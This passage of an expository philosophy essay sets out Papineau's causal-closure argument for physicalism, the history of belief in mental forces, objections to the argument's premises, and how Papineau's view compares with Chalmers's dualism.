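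Finally, Papineau objects to the idea of an inner nature. He thinks that if some other quantity did everything that mass does, it would be mass. The chess comparison makes inner natures seem more obvious than they are, because we can see that a bishop is ivory, whereas physicists know electrons only by what they do.

### The causal argument

Physicalists turn the same difficulty into an argument for their own view. Vicente (2006), in *On the Causal Completeness of Physics*, reports that an increasing number of writers consider it the best argument for physicalism, if not the only one. As Gertler sets it out, Papineau's version goes roughly like this:

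1. Some experiences have physical effects.
2. Every physical effect has a purely physical history that is enough to cause it.
3. The physical effects of experiences don't always have two separate causes, each sufficient by itself.
4. So the experiences that have physical effects are part of their physical causes.

The second premise is causal closure. *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* (Papineau 2005) states it carefully, adding "insofar as it has a sufficient immediate cause at all" to allow for random events. Few subjects other than physics are closed in this way. A meteorologist can't explain all of the weather by earlier weather, for example, because burning coal and oil affects it too. Closure still allows for nonphysical things that have no effect on bodies, perhaps including numbers.

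Taken strictly, the argument implies that being in pain is a physical property, so a creature with a very different body could not be in pain. Many physicalists prefer to say that pain is nothing over and above some physical state, which may differ from species to species. They can illustrate this with a pigeon that pecks at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson tile, the tile's redness and its crimsonness both seem to explain the pecking, but they aren't independent causes, because being crimson is a way of being red.

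### Why scientists stopped believing in mental forces

Papineau says that closure is a fairly recent discovery. Descartes thought that the total amount of motion in the world, mass multiplied by speed, stays the same. This allowed the mind to affect the body by changing the direction in which particles in the brain move without changing their speed. Leibniz showed that the conserved quantity is momentum, which depends on direction as well as speed. A car that rounds a bend at a steady speed keeps its "amount of motion" in Descartes's sense, but its momentum changes. Leibniz's physics left the mind no way to affect the body, and he concluded that the two never affect each other but run in a harmony that God arranged.

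Newton's followers believed in forces as well as collisions and had no fixed list of forces, so many accepted mental and vital forces alongside gravity and magnetism. When physicists established the conservation of energy in the mid-nineteenth century, mental forces were still possible, but only if they obeyed strict laws. Some Victorians thought the mind stores "nervous energy" and releases it in action.

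Papineau thinks physiologists did the most to change this. During the twentieth century they studied nerve cells in great detail and found no sign of any force that doesn't also occur outside living bodies. In 1952, for example, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the nerve impulse in a squid with equations for the sodium and potassium that flow through the cell's membrane. From these they calculated that the impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. Papineau adds that if mental forces did move matter, physicists could find anomalies by looking inside people's heads and would not need expensive particle accelerators.

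This also explains why most philosophers became physicalists only in the second half of the century, although the explanatory gap was no less obvious then than before. The best-known modern arguments for physicalism date from the 1950s and 1960s, and Papineau shows that they all assume closure in some form. For example, Smart's objection that sensations would be "danglers" assumes that they have no physical effects.

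### Objections to the premises

Epiphenomenalists reject the first premise, and must accept the lucky coincidence described above. The second premise faces more varied objections. One is that physiologists' failure to find mental forces may prove little if they looked in the wrong way, just as someone who visits his cellar only by day has no good evidence that it contains no bats. Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, grant the point about the cellar but reply that no other kind of investigation has found such forces either. The evidence against mental forces does seem strong for single nerve cells, but nobody has followed a human decision through all the cells involved. A dualist could suppose that the mind acts only when very many cells work together, and *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* argues that some views on which minds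 emerge from complex bodies are consistent with even the strongest plausible closure principles. Still, there is so far no evidence for such forces.

The philosopher Carl Hempel raised a problem about the word "physical". If it means whatever current physicists recognise, closure is probably false, because physicists will discover more. If it means whatever they will eventually recognise, nobody knows what closure means. Montero and Papineau answer that "physical" need only mean "not basically mental" for this argument. The argument still works if physicists discover new forces, as long as those forces aren't mental.

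*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* addresses the worry that fundamental physics may contain no causes, only equations relating one state of the world to another. Papineau replies that closure can be stated without the word "cause". It is enough if earlier physical states and the laws of physics fix the chances of later ones.

Gertler's objection suits Russellian monists best. She grants that physicists can fully explain an event's structure and how it changes, but says that no experiment could show that there is nothing more to the event. If there is more, an explanation that mentions experience might not be redundant. This is correct, but it only allows for the possibility of an inner nature, and we need some other reason to believe in one.

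To deny the third premise, a dualist has to say that the woman's pain and her nerve activity are each enough to make her phone the dentist, like a gunshot and a bolt of lightning that hit a man at the same moment. Papineau objects that either one alone would have killed the man, but nobody thinks the woman would have phoned without the pain. He also asks why the two causes always occur together. Chalmers's laws would explain this, since they make pain accompany the nerve activity, but the pain would still add nothing to what the nerves had already done.

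The remaining objection to such double causes is that they are wasteful. Gertler doubts that this counts for much, because she thinks nobody has shown, without circular reasoning, that simpler theories are more likely to be true. However, if simplicity counted for nothing, we would have no reason to reject the shadow gene. Her better point is that simplicity helps us choose only between theories that fit the data equally well, and dualists say that physicalism doesn't fit the data about experience.

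### The record of past reductions

Physicalists, including Rovelli, also argue that because scientists have explained heredity, life and heat physically, they will probably explain experience physically too. Chalmers replies, as he does to the comparison with vitalism, that those problems concerned what physical objects observably do, so solving them gives little reason to expect success with a different kind of problem.

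This is a good reply if experience is different, but a reader who isn't sure of that can still count the record as some evidence for physicalism.

The record also includes electromagnetism, so it doesn't support the claim that everything reduces to something simpler. It better supports the narrower claim that when physicists have had to add something basic, such as charge, they have found it in very simple things like electrons. So Levine's difficulty about basic facts that first appear in animals arises for dualist laws that begin with brains as well as for brute identities. It doesn't arise for Russellian monism, which places experience or its ingredients at the most basic level of the world.

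Chalmers's reply to the induction doesn't answer the causal argument, which doesn't depend on pain resembling heat or heredity. The causal argument relies only on the claims that pain moves people's hands and that physical causes are enough to move them.

### Agreeing about the gap

Papineau and Chalmers agree that Mary could not work out from the physical facts what it is like to see red, and both take the causal closure of physics seriously. Papineau argues that the pain of the woman on the phone makes her call, and that physical causes are enough to make her call, so her pain is physical. He attributes our inability to deduce this to our concepts. Chalmers thinks that a connection nobody could derive, even in principle, is a law between two different things, so he concludes that pain is not physical. He then has to choose between epiphenomenalism, gaps in physical causation, and Russell's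 idea that physical things have inner natures.

Papineau's main difficulty is that he has to accept an identity that even an ideal reasoner could not derive from physics, and Gertler points out that dualists assume there are no such brute connections. Chalmers's main difficulty is that he has to accept interactionism (the view that the mind moves the body), epiphenomenalism or Russellian monism. More physiology could help Papineau against interactionists, or refute him if it turned up a nerve cell that fired without a physical cause. It could not help him against epiphenomenalists or Russellian monists, who expect physiologists to find the same things he does.

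So people who agree on every experiment and on the explanatory gap can still differ over which claim they would sooner give up. Someone has a good reason to be a physicalist if she is more confident that her toothache causes her to call the dentist than that every identity must be derivable. She could become a Russellian monist instead, but then she would have to explain how small experiences combine into a toothache, and for now physicalism seems less demanding.
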